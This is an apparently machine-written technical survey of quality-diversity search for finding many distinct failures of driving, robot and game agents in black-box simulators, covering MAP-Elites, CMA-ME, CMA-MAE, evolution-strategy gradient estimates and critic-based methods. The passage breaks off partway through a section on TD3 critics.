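# Estimated gradients for quality-diversity search in black-box simulators

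## Searching a simulator for many different failures

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimisation methods that return a large collection of solutions, each good in a different way. Researchers have used it to find walking gaits for robots and to generate levels for video games. It is also useful for testing automated agents such as driving programs, robot controllers and game players. A tester runs the agent in a simulator and looks for situations in which it fails, and finding many distinct failures is more useful than finding the same one repeatedly. This search is harder in practice because most simulators return only a score for each run, without the gradient, which describes how the score would change if the inputs changed slightly. Some methods estimate the gradient by running extra simulations, and others work without it.

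An ordinary optimiser is poorly suited to finding many different failures because it tends to find the same one repeatedly. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for roads on which a simulated self-driving car would leave the track. One of its methods was a genetic search, which mutates known failures and keeps the mutants that a learned predictor rates as most likely to make the car fail. On average, the car failed on 36.8 of the 50 roads this search proposed per run, but 33.0 of those were exact copies of failures already in the car's training log, and the rest amounted to little more than one kind of crash. The search started from those logged failures, so some repetition was to be expected.

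The same thing also happens without such a start. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested robot controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They ran CMA-ES, a widely used optimiser that needs no derivatives, with the failure rate as its only target. It found hundreds of scenes in which the robots often failed, but the scenes clustered around a few configurations. A quality-diversity search with the same budget of 3,200 runs found a more varied set of scenes for all three controllers, and a larger set for the most robust one.

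The worst case may also be uninformative. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, studied a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick while the robot infers which bottle the person wants. The worst possible scenario is a user who pushes the stick the wrong way throughout, which is easy to find but will hardly ever happen. A tester would rather know how noisy the user's input can be before the system fails, or how close together two bottles can stand. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis mapped failures by user noise and bottle distance, they found one they had not expected. With one bottle behind the other, the robot stopped at the nearer bottle even though the simulated user steered almost perfectly towards the farther one. They traced this to a cost function that dropped sharply near any object. Nothing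 in a search for the single worst run directs it towards near-perfect users.

### Objective, measures and archive

The tester chooses an objective and a set of measures. The objective, f, is the number to maximise for each solution. In failure-finding, it is usually some form of bad performance by the tested agent, the fixed agent whose failures the tester seeks. For the robot arm, it was the time taken to reach the bottle. The measures, m₁ to mₖ, are numbers that describe how a solution behaves, such as the distance between the bottles, without rating it as good or bad. They form the axes of a grid called the archive. Each cell keeps the solution with the highest objective value found so far among those whose measures fall in its range.

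Suppose the tested agent is a driving program and the objective is the severity of a crash on a scale from 0 to 10. The measures are impact speed and the other car's angle of approach, each divided into three ranges, giving nine cells. Four cells already hold a crash. The arrows show the effect of two new crashes.

| | Head-on | Side-on | From behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | empty | empty |
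| Medium | empty | 6 → 9 | empty → 3 |
| Fast | 8 | empty | 5 |

Two numbers summarize an archive. The QD score is the sum of the objective over all filled cells, here 4 + 6 + 8 + 5 = 23. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a solution, here 4 of 9, or 44%. If the search then finds a medium-speed crash from behind with severity 3, the crash fills an empty cell, which raises the QD score to 26 and coverage to 56%. If it next finds a medium-speed side-on crash with severity 9, that crash replaces the one in its cell, which had severity 6. The QD score rises by 3 to 29, and coverage doesn't change. A fast head-on crash with severity 7 would change neither number, because its cell already holds a crash with severity 8.

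The two insertions each add 3 points to the QD score, although one is a mild crash of a new kind and the other a severe crash of a known kind. This is a reason to report coverage alongside the QD score. But coverage counts every filled cell, including cells whose best solution is a run in which the tested agent performed well, so 60% coverage does not mean that the agent fails in 60% of the grid. The QD score also only makes sense if the objective is never negative. In one image-generation benchmark in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2023), a penalty pushed objectives below zero, and a basic algorithm ended with a QD score of −937 because each solution it stored with a negative objective lowered the total, while an empty cell would have left it unchanged.

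### The MAP-Elites loop

Most methods in this field descend from MAP-Elites, which can be written in only a few lines of code. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes it in full.

1. Generate a batch of random solutions, evaluate each in the simulator, and place each in the cell that matches its measures. If two land in the same cell, keep the better one.
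2. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its solution, a list of numbers θ.
3. Alter the copy slightly, usually with Gaussian noise: θ′ = θ + σN(0, I), where σ sets the size of the change.
4. Evaluate θ′ and record its objective and measures.
5. If the matching cell is empty or its occupant scores lower, store θ′ there. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The archive spreads because an altered copy often lands in a different cell from its parent. A mediocre solution in one cell can lead to an excellent one in another. The search can't aim directly at empty cells because nobody knows in advance which list of numbers will produce which behaviour. For the same reason, it is unclear why a cell is still empty when the search ends. As Mouret and Clune point out, physics may rule the combination out, or the search may have missed it. A tester therefore can't take empty cells as evidence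 of safety.

If bottles land on a table at random, most of the distances between them are close to the average, so random sampling rarely finds very near or very far pairs. In the robot-arm experiments of Fontaine and Nikolaidis, each search ran 10,000 evaluations. With an archive sorted by bottle distance and the apparent rationality of the user, random sampling covered 22.3% of the cells, the pure optimiser CMA-ES 24.8% and MAP-Elites 62.8%. When they sorted the archive by bottle distance and the noise in the user's steering instead, random sampling covered 48.4%, more than CMA-ES (38.9%) but less than MAP-Elites (63.0%).

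In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on the uniform choice in step 2 by favouring parents with traits that predict long-lasting offspring. A moderate bias matched uniform choice, and a strong one lowered the QD score.

### Emitters and CMA-ME

The noise in step 3 is the same in every direction, regardless of which directions have produced useful solutions before. Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019) replaced it with noise that adapts in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*. Their algorithm, CMA-ME, keeps the MAP-Elites archive and runs several modified copies of CMA-ES alongside it. They called these copies emitters, and the word now covers any part of a quality-diversity algorithm that proposes new solutions.

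An emitter in CMA-ME maintains a Gaussian distribution over solutions, with a centre and a covariance matrix that describes its spread in each direction. It draws a batch of solutions, evaluates them, and computes each one's archive improvement Δ, the amount by which the solution raises the QD score. This is the solution's full objective if its cell was empty, or its gain over the old occupant if it was not. The emitter then ranks the batch. In the usual version, solutions that filled an empty cell come first, ordered by objective, followed by solutions that improved an occupied cell, ordered by gain. Finally, the emitter moves the centre towards the top-ranked solutions and stretches the distribution along the directions in which they lay. If nothing in the batch improved the archive, the emitter restarts from a randomly chosen solution in the archive.

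In the crash example, both insertions had a Δ of 3. CMA-ME would rank the mild crash from behind above the severe side-on crash because the mild crash filled an empty cell. It would do so even if the side-on crash had scored the maximum of 10.

CMA-ME is a plain emitter because it computes no separate gradient estimate, but Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, notes that ranking candidates by improvement and shifting the sampling distribution approximately follows a natural gradient of the QD score, which is a gradient corrected for the shape of that distribution. The gradient information comes from candidates that the search had to evaluate anyway.

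Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues used CMA-ME to search for the weights of a neural network that played the card game Hearthstone, and more than doubled the QD score of MAP-Elites. But on a standard mathematical benchmark with a 100 by 100 archive, CMA-ME later scored lower than MAP-Elites, 36.5 against 41.6.

### The soft archive of CMA-MAE

That later result comes from Fontaine and Nikolaidis, who used it to motivate a repair. They argued that CMA-ME leaves good regions too early. Suppose it finds a solution with objective 99 in a cell whose current solution has 0.3. The improvement is 98.7, so the cloud moves toward the new solution. In the next round it finds a solution with objective 100 in the same cell. This solution is better, but the improvement is only 1, so the cloud drifts away while the search is still making progress there.

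Their algorithm, CMA-MAE, gives each cell a threshold t that starts at a chosen minimum. A new solution enters if its objective f exceeds t, its improvement is f − t, and the threshold then moves only part of the way up:

t ← (1 − α)t + αf

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose five solutions with objective 100 arrive in one cell whose threshold starts at 0. CMA-ME would record improvements of 100, 0, 0, 0, 0. With α = 0.5, the soft archive would record 100, 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25, so the reward for searching that region shrinks gradually. In the crash example, if the crash of severity 8 had been the first in its cell, the threshold there would be 4, and the fast head-on crash of severity 7 would now count as an improvement of 3. As stated, the rule would also let the severity 7 crash overwrite the severity 8 crash, so an implementation has to keep a separate record of the best solution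 in each cell.

With α = 0 the threshold never moves and the algorithm optimizes only the objective, like CMA-ES, while with α = 1 it behaves like CMA-ME. Intermediate values work much better than either. On the benchmark just mentioned, the QD score was between 60 and 65 for every value tried from 0.001 to 0.1, compared with 5.8 at α = 0 and 37.0 at α = 1. The exact setting matters little, although a finer grid needs a larger α because each cell receives fewer visits.

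The soft archive also helps when the objective is nearly flat, as failure scores often are. On a flat objective, CMA-ME gets no signal once a cell is full. In CMA-MAE, the threshold keeps rising in cells that the search visits often, so the search moves toward rarely visited cells, where improvements are larger. Zhao and colleagues ran each robot scene only four times, so the failure rate could take only a few values and most new scenes tied with the one already in their cell. They adopted the CMA-MAE thresholds, with α = 0.1, so that CMA-ES could rank scenes more finely.

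### Why simulators give no derivatives

With exact derivatives of the objective and the measures, much of this sampling would be unnecessary. On the same benchmark, an algorithm with access to them, CMA-MEGA, filled every cell of the archive, where CMA-MAE filled 83% and CMA-ME 43%. (Derivatives are no guarantee of victory: when the task was to search the inputs of an image generator, CMA-MAE beat CMA-MEGA, which Fontaine and Nikolaidis put down to the awkward curvature of that space.)

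Simulators of physical agents rarely supply gradients. One reason is that forces switch on abruptly when a foot meets the ground or a bumper meets a wall. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that such contact can violate the assumption that a local derivative exists. Discrete events cause a further problem. If the objective is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, moving the other car by a centimetre usually doesn't change it, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the boundary between crashing and not crashing. Some simulators are also closed. A commercial game engine or a proprietary vehicle simulator may let the tester only set inputs and read outputs. Even with an open simulator, a derivative of the outcome would have to pass through every decision the tested agent makes over hundreds of time steps.

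This is an engineering limit that some simulators avoid. *A Review of Differentiable Simulators* (2024) catalogues physics engines that compute gradients, with special contact models to handle the jumps. But a tester whose agent already runs in an ordinary simulator can seldom move it to one of these. The simulator is then a black box, which the tester can run and observe but which returns no derivatives of its outcomes.

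### What a Markov decision process adds

Everything so far treats an evaluation as a single event that takes in numbers and returns an objective and some measures. *Efficient Exploration using Model-Based Quality-Diversity with Gradients* (2022) describes this as the normal mode of quality-diversity methods, which work on entire episodes. But if the solution is an agent that acts in the simulator, each episode consists of a sequence of steps.

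The usual formal description is a Markov decision process. At each time step t the agent observes a state s, and its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, picks an action a. The simulator returns a reward r(s, a) and a next state, drawn from probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, define the objective of a policy with weights φ as its expected discounted return:

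f(φ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward 50 steps away is multiplied by about 0.6. When the policy belongs to an adversarial agent, which acts inside the simulator to make the tested agent fail, the tested agent never changes, so it counts as part of the environment, along with the road and the weather.

Because the objective is a sum over steps, a method can learn from individual steps as well as from the episode's total. Suppose an adversarial car brakes hard at step 212 of a 300-step episode and causes a collision at step 220. A score for the whole episode is a single number, so the braking shares the credit with 299 other actions. With a record of the individual steps, a method can work out that a crash became much more likely right after the braking, and make braking in that kind of state more likely.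 Critics, which are networks trained to predict the future reward of an action in a state, use this step-level information.

A measure can be any function of how the policy behaves, and it need not break down by steps. Tjanaka and colleagues therefore treated the measures as black boxes, even where they broke the objective down that way.

### Agents and scenarios as solutions

Failure searches look for either adversarial agents or scenarios. An adversarial agent reacts to what happens at every time step. It is usually a neural network, so the solution is a list of thousands of weights. A scenario is a set of simulator settings under which the tested agent runs, and it takes far fewer numbers to describe. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used 9 or 11 for their robot arm scenarios: two coordinates for each of two or three bottles, plus five deviations in the user's path. Zhao and colleagues used 25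 for object positions, camera, lighting and colours. Xu and colleagues used 24 for a road and 47 for the starting posture of a simulated humanoid.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MADRID, which searches for game situations that expose weaknesses in TiZero, a strong football-playing agent. Its archive sorts the situations by the position of the ball, using 160 cells across the pitch, and its objective is how much worse TiZero does than a reference player from the same situation. The solutions are starting positions, so MADRID searches scenarios even though the game has many agents.

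Scenarios and adversarial agents differ most obviously in size. A covariance matrix over a scenario's 25 numbers is tiny, while one over an agent's thousands of weights has millions of entries. The difference in timing matters at least as much. A scenario is fixed before the first time step and takes no actions afterwards, so there are no separate actions to credit for the outcome. A method that relies on information from within an episode is therefore well suited to searching for adversarial agents, but its value in searching for scenarios is doubtful. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. The five path deviations in the robot-arm study amount to a very simple script for a simulated person, and Nikolaidis explicitly allows scenario parameters to include the policies of other agents. If those policies are large networks, the scenario search is effectively an agent search.

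There are four alternative approaches to these two jobs. Evolution-strategy methods score many randomly perturbed copies of a solution over whole episodes and combine the scores into a gradient. PGA-ME and DCG-ME train a critic on recorded time steps and use it to compute gradients without running the simulator again for each gradient. PPGA runs fresh episodes with a single search policy, computes policy gradients from their individual steps, and branches new candidates from that policy. Plain emitters such as CMA-MAE don't estimate gradients and use every evaluation to test a candidate that could itself enter the archive.

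## Gradients estimated from perturbed policies

Evolution strategies need only the total score that each perturbed copy of a policy earns in an episode. They date back to the 1970s, but researchers long doubted that they could work with large neural networks. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that a very simple version can. This version is known as OpenAI-ES, and the quality-diversity methods in this section all build on it.

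### The estimator

Let θ be the policy's weights and f(θ) its objective. As with the crash objective that is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, f may have no useful derivative. OpenAI-ES therefore climbs a blurred version of f, the average score of randomly perturbed copies:

f_σ(θ) = E[ f(θ + σε) ], with ε drawn from N(0, I)

The number σ sets the size of the perturbations. For the crash objective, f_σ(θ) is the probability that a perturbed copy causes a crash. This probability changes smoothly with θ even though f itself is discontinuous.

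To get the gradient, write z = θ + σε for a perturbed copy. Its probability density p(z) is a Gaussian centred on θ, so f_σ(θ) = ∫ f(z) p(z) dz. Here θ appears only in the density, which means that nobody has to differentiate f. The derivative of the density with respect to θ is p(z)(z − θ)/σ², or p(z) ε/σ, and so

∇f_σ(θ) = (1/σ) E[ f(θ + σε) ε ]

Replacing the expectation with an average over N copies gives the estimate:

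g = (1/(Nσ)) Σᵢ f(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

The formula weights each perturbation by the score of the perturbed copy. It works for any number the simulator returns at the end of an episode, so replacing f with a measure gives an estimate of that measure's gradient.

### A two-parameter example

Suppose an adversarial car has a policy with only two weights, currently θ = (1, 2), and the objective is f(θ) = 10 − (θ₁ − 3)² − (θ₂ − 1)². The search has no access to this formula. The true gradient at θ is (4, −2), so the first weight should rise and the second should fall. With σ = 0.1, four perturbed copies of the policy score as follows.

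| Perturbation ε | Copy θ + σε | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (1.1, 2.05) | 5.2875 |
| (−1, −0.5) | (0.9, 1.95) | 4.6875 |
| (−0.5, 1) | (0.95, 2.1) | 4.5875 |
| (0.5, −1) | (1.05, 1.9) | 5.3875 |

An estimate from the first and third copies alone is (1/0.2) × [5.2875 × (1, 0.5) + 4.5875 × (−0.5, 1)], or about (15.0, 36.2). This is badly wrong because both scores are close to 5, and that shared value outweighs the small difference between them.

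With all four copies, the shared part cancels because each perturbation appears once with each sign. The first pair differs by 0.6 and the second by −0.8, so the estimate is (1/0.4) × [0.6 × (1, 0.5) − 0.8 × (−0.5, 1)] = (2.5, −1.25). This is too short but points in exactly the right direction. Using perturbations in opposite pairs is called mirrored sampling, and Salimans and colleagues always did it.

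The estimated direction is exactly right only because the two pairs are perpendicular and equally long. If the second pair had been (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1), both of its copies would have scored 4.9875, so the pair would have contributed nothing. The estimate would then be (1.5, 0.75), which has the wrong sign for the second weight, an error that more pairs would fix.

OpenAI-ES also replaces the scores with their ranks, spread evenly from −0.5 for the worst copy to 0.5 for the best. In the table, the scores become 1/6, −1/6, −1/2 and 1/2, and the estimate points along (1, −1) rather than (2, −1). The estimate loses some accuracy, but a single copy with an outlying score of 1,000 can no longer dominate the sum. Salimans and colleagues found that ranking also made the search less likely to settle early into a poor local optimum.

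### The case for using only total scores

Reinforcement learning usually explores by adding noise to each action. Over an episode of T time steps, the noise from T separate actions obscures the effect of any one of them, and the variance of a simple policy gradient grows nearly in proportion to T. An evolution strategy adds noise once, to the weights, so the corresponding variance doesn't depend on T. Reinforcement learning can shorten the effective episode, for example by discounting later rewards or training a critic, but this can bias the gradient when actions have long-lasting effects. Evolution strategies, which use only the total score of an episode, therefore look attractive for cases such as an adversarial car that blocks a lane early on and causes a crash 500 steps later.

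Evolution strategies are also unusually easy to run in parallel. If the machines share their random seeds beforehand, each can reconstruct the others' perturbations, so they only need to exchange one score per episode. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. The method also avoids backpropagation through the policy network, which reduces the computation per episode by about two thirds.

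The evolution strategy needed a moderate amount of simulation compared with TRPO, a policy-gradient method. To match TRPO's final performance, it took about 7 and 8 times as many time steps on two difficult walking tasks, and between 0.3 and 1.2 times as many on four other control tasks. It also found humanoid gaits that TRPO never produced, such as walking sideways or backwards, which is encouraging for finding diverse behaviours. But the method was unreliable without some changes to the networks. On some Atari games, for example, the perturbed networks tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen, until Salimans and colleagues normalised the networks' internal signals.

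### How the error grows with the number of parameters

The weak point of the estimator is accuracy in high dimensions. Suppose f is nearly linear close to θ, so that each mirrored pair measures the slope along its perturbation exactly. With P pairs and n parameters, the estimate equals the true gradient plus a random error whose squared length is about n/P times the gradient's. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is then roughly

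√( P / (P + n) )

A cosine of 1 means perfect alignment, and 0 means the estimate is useless. Fifty pairs give a cosine of 0.98 for two parameters, 0.82 for a scenario of 25 numbers, and only 0.05 for a policy with 20,000 weights. To keep the accuracy constant, the number of copies has to grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured this on handwritten digit recognition, where the exact gradient is available for comparison. For their network of 3.27 million weights, the estimate from 10,000 copies had a correlation of 3.9% with the exact gradient, and it took about 274,000 copies to reach 20%. (The formula above gives both figures if the copies came in mirrored pairs.) Even at 3.9% correlation, the network classified 96.99% of the digits correctly after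 2,000 updates, compared with 98.69% with exact gradients.

Such a poor direction can be enough because the errors in successive updates are random and largely cancel, while the small useful part adds up. But this takes many updates of the same network, and a quality-diversity search has an archive to fill and can't make thousands of updates for each cell. Digit recognition also has no simulator noise, so 3.9% is a favourable figure for a network of that size.

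Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, are more pessimistic. They compared random perturbations with finite differences, which change one parameter at a time and need one extra evaluation per parameter, or 20,000 for 20,000 parameters. For the same number of parameters, their bound for random perturbations requires about 29 million evaluations to guarantee with 90% probability that the error is at most half the length of the gradient. The bound is loose, but they show that the true requirement also grows linearly with the number of parameters, and they see no advantage in random directions for standard optimisers. They also show that a very small σ magnifies the noise, because the difference between two scores shrinks with σ while the noise in them does not, and the estimate divides both by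 σ.

Salimans and colleagues answer the worry about size by arguing that having more weights does not necessarily make a problem harder. If a network receives every input twice, it has twice as many weights but nothing more to learn, and an evolution strategy does equally well on it once σ and the step size are halved. On Atari, they got slightly better results with larger networks. The point is fair for redundant weights, since errors in directions that don't affect behaviour do no harm. But a tester can't use it to predict how many perturbed copies a particular adversarial agent will need. Finite differences would be more accurate, but few testers can run 20,000 episodes for one gradient, so in practice most have to use a crude estimate or do without one.

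### ME-ES: a gradient search inside MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites relies on random mutations, which rarely improve a large network. In *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution*, Colas, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) replaced the mutations with OpenAI-ES. Their algorithm, ME-ES, picks a policy from the archive and improves it for 10 generations. In each generation, it runs 10,000 perturbed copies for one episode each, moves the policy along the estimated gradient, and evaluates the new policy over 30 episodes. Only the new policy is a candidate for the archive, so each candidate requires 10,030 episodes.

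The main version alternates between two phases. The exploit phase starts from a policy in one of the best cells and follows the gradient of the objective. The explore phase starts from one of the five most novel cells and follows the gradient of novelty, which is the average distance in measure space between a policy and its 10 nearest neighbours among all the policies tried so far. Novelty has no natural breakdown into rewards for individual steps, but an evolution strategy does not need one, since each copy's measures are enough to compute its novelty.

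The first experiment tested whether an archive of walking gaits could help a damaged robot. The robot was a simulated four-legged "ant" whose policies had about 100,000 weights. The measures were the share of time each leg touched the ground, divided into 10 ranges per leg, for 10,000 cells in total. After building the archive, Colas and colleagues disabled one of the eight joints or one of the four legs, then ran a separate search of the archive for a gait that still worked. For comparison, they ran MAP-Elites with ordinary mutations for the same number of episodes, which allowed it up to 334 candidates for every one from ME-ES.

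Plain MAP-Elites filled orders of magnitude more cells, but the gaits it recovered scored around 1,000, the same as an ant standing still. ME-ES recovered a moving gait for every kind of damage, whether it used both phases or only the exploit phase. With only the explore phase, it did no better than plain MAP-Elites. On this task, recovery depended on following the objective's gradient, and coverage was a poor guide to whether the archive was useful.

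The explore phase proved useful in the second set of experiments, where pursuing the objective directly gets the agent stuck. In one task, a humanoid is rewarded for moving forward but faces a U-shaped wall. In the other, an ant has to reach a goal in a maze where the direct route is a dead end.

| Search | Humanoid and wall | Ant maze |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | stuck at about 3,000 | stuck at −27 |
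| Explore only | only slightly above 3,000 | near the goal |
| Even blend of objective and novelty | got round the wall | stuck at −27 |
| ME-ES, alternating phases | got round the wall | near the goal |

Pure exploration failed with the humanoid because the space was open and the search could keep finding new places unrelated to the task. An even blend of the two gradients failed in the maze because they pointed in opposing directions. Alternating between the gradients worked in both tasks, as did adjusting the blend during the search. These results come from five runs per method.

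### MEMES: many strategies at once

ME-ES uses 10,000 episodes for one step of one policy. In *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) spread a similar number over many policies. Their algorithm, MEMES, runs 32 evolution strategies in parallel, each with 512 perturbed copies of its policy. Each generation therefore uses 16,384 copies and produces 32 candidates for the archive instead of one. Half of the strategies optimize the objective and half optimize novelty. Flageat et al. found little benefit from more than 512 copies per strategy.

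MEMES also drops the fixed limit of 10 generations. A strategy restarts from a random archive cell only after it has failed more than 32 times in a row to produce a policy that enters the archive. Under this rule, strategies lasted between 143 and 388 generations on average, depending on the task and the type of strategy. This suggests that ME-ES stopped updating its policies much too early, which fits the argument that a poor gradient estimate needs many updates to be useful.

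Flageat and colleagues compared MEMES with ten other methods on four tasks. MEMES had the highest QD score on a robot arm with 1,000 joints. On a six-legged robot, it tied with a version of MAP-Elites that used as many evaluations per generation. On the ant, it beat the critic-based method PGA-ME on QD score and coverage, although PGA-ME found the best single gait. On a version of the ant task with a trap in the ant's path, only MEMES got round it. MEMES's objective-following strategies made small moves in measure space, usually less than the width of a cell on the ant and the six-legged robot. Moves this short can improve a weak cell without leaving it, whereas PGA-ME's policy gradients tended to push policies farther away.

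Each ant run behind these results lasted 2,000 generations and used almost 33 million episodes for the perturbed copies alone. The trap runs lasted five times as long. An ant run took 77 minutes, about half the time PGA-ME needed, on a simulator that runs thousands of episodes at once on a graphics processor. The same run would take more than a year on a single machine with a driving simulator that needs one second per episode. Flageat and colleagues recommend the method only where evaluations take little compute and are easy to run in parallel.

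### Branching in CMA-MEGA

ME-ES and MEMES follow one gradient at a time, either towards a better objective or away from everything seen before. Neither can target a particular change, such as a crash at a lower speed but the same angle. *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021) made this possible with CMA-MEGA, which relies on exact gradients. CMA-MEGA keeps a single search policy θ and repeats the following steps.

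1. Evaluate θ, offer it to the archive, and compute the gradient of the objective and of each of the k measures at θ. Scale every gradient to length 1.
2. Draw a batch of coefficient lists (c₀, c₁, …, cₖ) from a Gaussian distribution.
3. Turn each list into a new candidate, or branch: θ′ = θ + c₀∇f + c₁∇m₁ + … + cₖ∇mₖ.
4. Evaluate the branches, offer them to the archive, and rank them by archive improvement, in the same way as CMA-ME.
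5. Move θ towards the top-ranked branches, and use CMA-ES to shift and reshape the Gaussian towards the coefficients that produced them.
6. If nothing entered the archive, reset the Gaussian and restart from a random archive cell.

In the two-weight example, the objective's gradient (4, −2) is about (0.89, −0.45) when scaled to unit length. Suppose the only measure is the second weight, so its gradient is (0, 1). The coefficients (1, −0.5) then produce a branch at about (1.89, 1.05) with an objective of 8.8, and (0.5, 1) produce one at about (1.45, 2.78) with an objective of 4.4. If the first branch lands in a cell that already holds a solution with an objective of 8 and the second fills an empty cell, the second ranks higher. The next batch of coefficients therefore shifts towards higher values of the measure. Once those cells are full, branches in that direction bring less improvement and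 the coefficients shift again.

CMA-ES no longer has to model the weights, which is an advantage for large policies. With two measures, its covariance matrix has nine entries regardless of the policy's size.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested what each component contributes on a benchmark with 1,000 parameters. A method that combined the objective's gradient with random mutations covered 1.7% of the archive. Adding the measure gradients, with coefficients drawn from a fixed distribution, raised coverage to 92%, and adapting the coefficients raised it to 100%. On a simulated arm with 1,000 joints, the same three methods covered 58%, 44% and 74%, so adding measure gradients helped there only when the coefficients were adapted. CMA-MEGA, the method that adapts them, computes its gradients only once per batch, at θ, whereas the two simpler methods need gradients for every solution they sample. This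 difference matters a great deal when each gradient has to be estimated by running episodes.

### CMA-MEGA (ES)

Tjanaka and colleagues adapted the algorithm to simulators without derivatives. Their version, CMA-MEGA (ES), changes only the first step, replacing the exact gradients with OpenAI-ES estimates. In each iteration, it evaluates 100 perturbed copies of the search policy, in 50 mirrored pairs with σ = 0.02, and then the search policy itself and its 99 branches, for a total of 200 evaluations.

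The algorithm uses the same 100 copies to estimate every gradient. Each episode returns the objective and all the measures, so the algorithm sorts the copies by objective to estimate one gradient, then by each measure in turn to estimate the others. For an ant with four measures, 100 episodes yield five gradients, and a fifth measure would require some arithmetic but no further simulation. This reuse is probably the best argument for evolution strategies in quality-diversity search. A critic can't readily provide the gradient of a measure such as the share of an episode that a foot is on the ground, so a second variant of the algorithm uses a critic for the objective but keeps the evolution strategy for the measures. Colas and colleagues had pointed to a similar advantage in ME-ES, where an extra objective would add only 30 episodes to the 10,000 already run.

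Each additional measure still adds a dimension to the archive and another coefficient to adapt. The estimates are also crude. The policies had about 20,000 weights, for which 50 pairs give a cosine of about 0.05 with the true gradient, before any noise from the simulator. Each estimate is a weighted sum of the same 50 random directions, so the branches in a given iteration cover only a small part of the space of possible policies. Ranking the branches by what they did offers some protection, because bad estimates lead to branches that fail to improve the archive and the search gives them little weight, but the episodes used to evaluate them are still lost. In a trial on four simulated walking robots, CMA-MEGA (ES) performed about as well as PGA-ME on two and much worse on the other two.

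### Whether to keep the perturbed copies

The main objection to these methods is that they discard the perturbed copies after using their scores. In ME-ES, more than 99% of episodes go to copies that can never enter the archive, and in CMA-MEGA (ES), half do. Yet the discarded copies are good candidates. In the trial just mentioned, MAP-Elites mutated its policies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.02, the same as the perturbations in CMA-MEGA (ES), so each discarded copy is the kind of mutant that MAP-Elites would have tried to add to the archive.

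Flageat and colleagues tested MEMES-all, a variant of MEMES that offers every perturbed copy of a policy to the archive. On the robot arm and the six-legged robot, repeated runs give identical results. MEMES-all clearly beat MEMES on QD score and coverage on the arm, and the two were about equal on the six-legged robot. On the two ant tasks, where the starting state and the motion vary randomly, the MEMES-all archive lost much of its apparent quality when Flageat and colleagues reran its policies.

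Each copy runs only once, which is a problem in the noisy tasks. Suppose an adversarial agent makes the tested agent crash in one episode out of 20. Among 100 copies that behave much the same, about five will record a crash, and an archive that accepts single runs will store some of them as reliable failures. The gradient estimate is much less affected because it averages over all the copies. Colas and colleagues left the copies out of ME-ES for a similar reason, since they wanted every policy in the archive to have a score averaged over 30 episodes.

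This argument is weaker for CMA-MEGA (ES), because Tjanaka and colleagues ran each branch only once as well. Noise can inflate a branch's score as easily as a copy's, so it is a reason to retest both rather than to exclude one of them. It would be sensible to offer the copies directly to the archive when the simulator is deterministic, and otherwise to rerun only those that would win a cell. Most copies would not win one and so would need no rerun. The order of insertion also matters in CMA-MEGA (ES). Copies inserted before the branches would fill nearby cells and shrink the improvements by which the algorithm ranks its branches, so it would be safer to add them after the ranking.

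## Gradients from a learned critic

An evolution strategy has to run new episodes for every gradient. But Tjanaka and colleagues point out that a trained critic, a network that predicts the future reward of an action, can provide a gradient for any policy without further simulation. A search with a thousand policies in its archive can therefore use the same critic to improve all of them.

Pierrot, Flajolet and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization*, explain why a learned critic needs less simulation than an evolution strategy. An episode of 3,000 time steps gives an evolution strategy one score, but it gives a critic 3,000 training examples, each reusable many times. The critic also has an easier problem. The policy of a simulated four-legged ant has about 20,000 weights but only eight outputs, one for each joint. An evolution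 strategy has to discover by trial how the weights affect the score, which is why its estimates get worse as networks grow. A critic only has to learn how the eight outputs affect later reward, and backpropagation then computes exactly how the weights affect the outputs.

The quality of these gradients depends on the critic's predictions, and *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) notes that critics get worse when rewards are sparse or deceptive. Every policy uses the same critic, so its errors affect them all.

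### How TD3 trains a critic

The methods in this section all train their critics with TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), which Scott Fujimoto, Herke van Hoof and David Meger introduced in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018). TD3 learns from a replay buffer of transitions, each of which records the state s, action a, reward r and next state s′ for one time step. The buffer typically holds a million transitions and discards the oldest first. The transitions can come from any policy, which suits quality-diversity search well because evaluating candidates for the archive already produces them.

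The critic Q(s, a) predicts the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. TD3 trains the critic to make its prediction for each action equal the immediate reward plus the discounted prediction for the next action.

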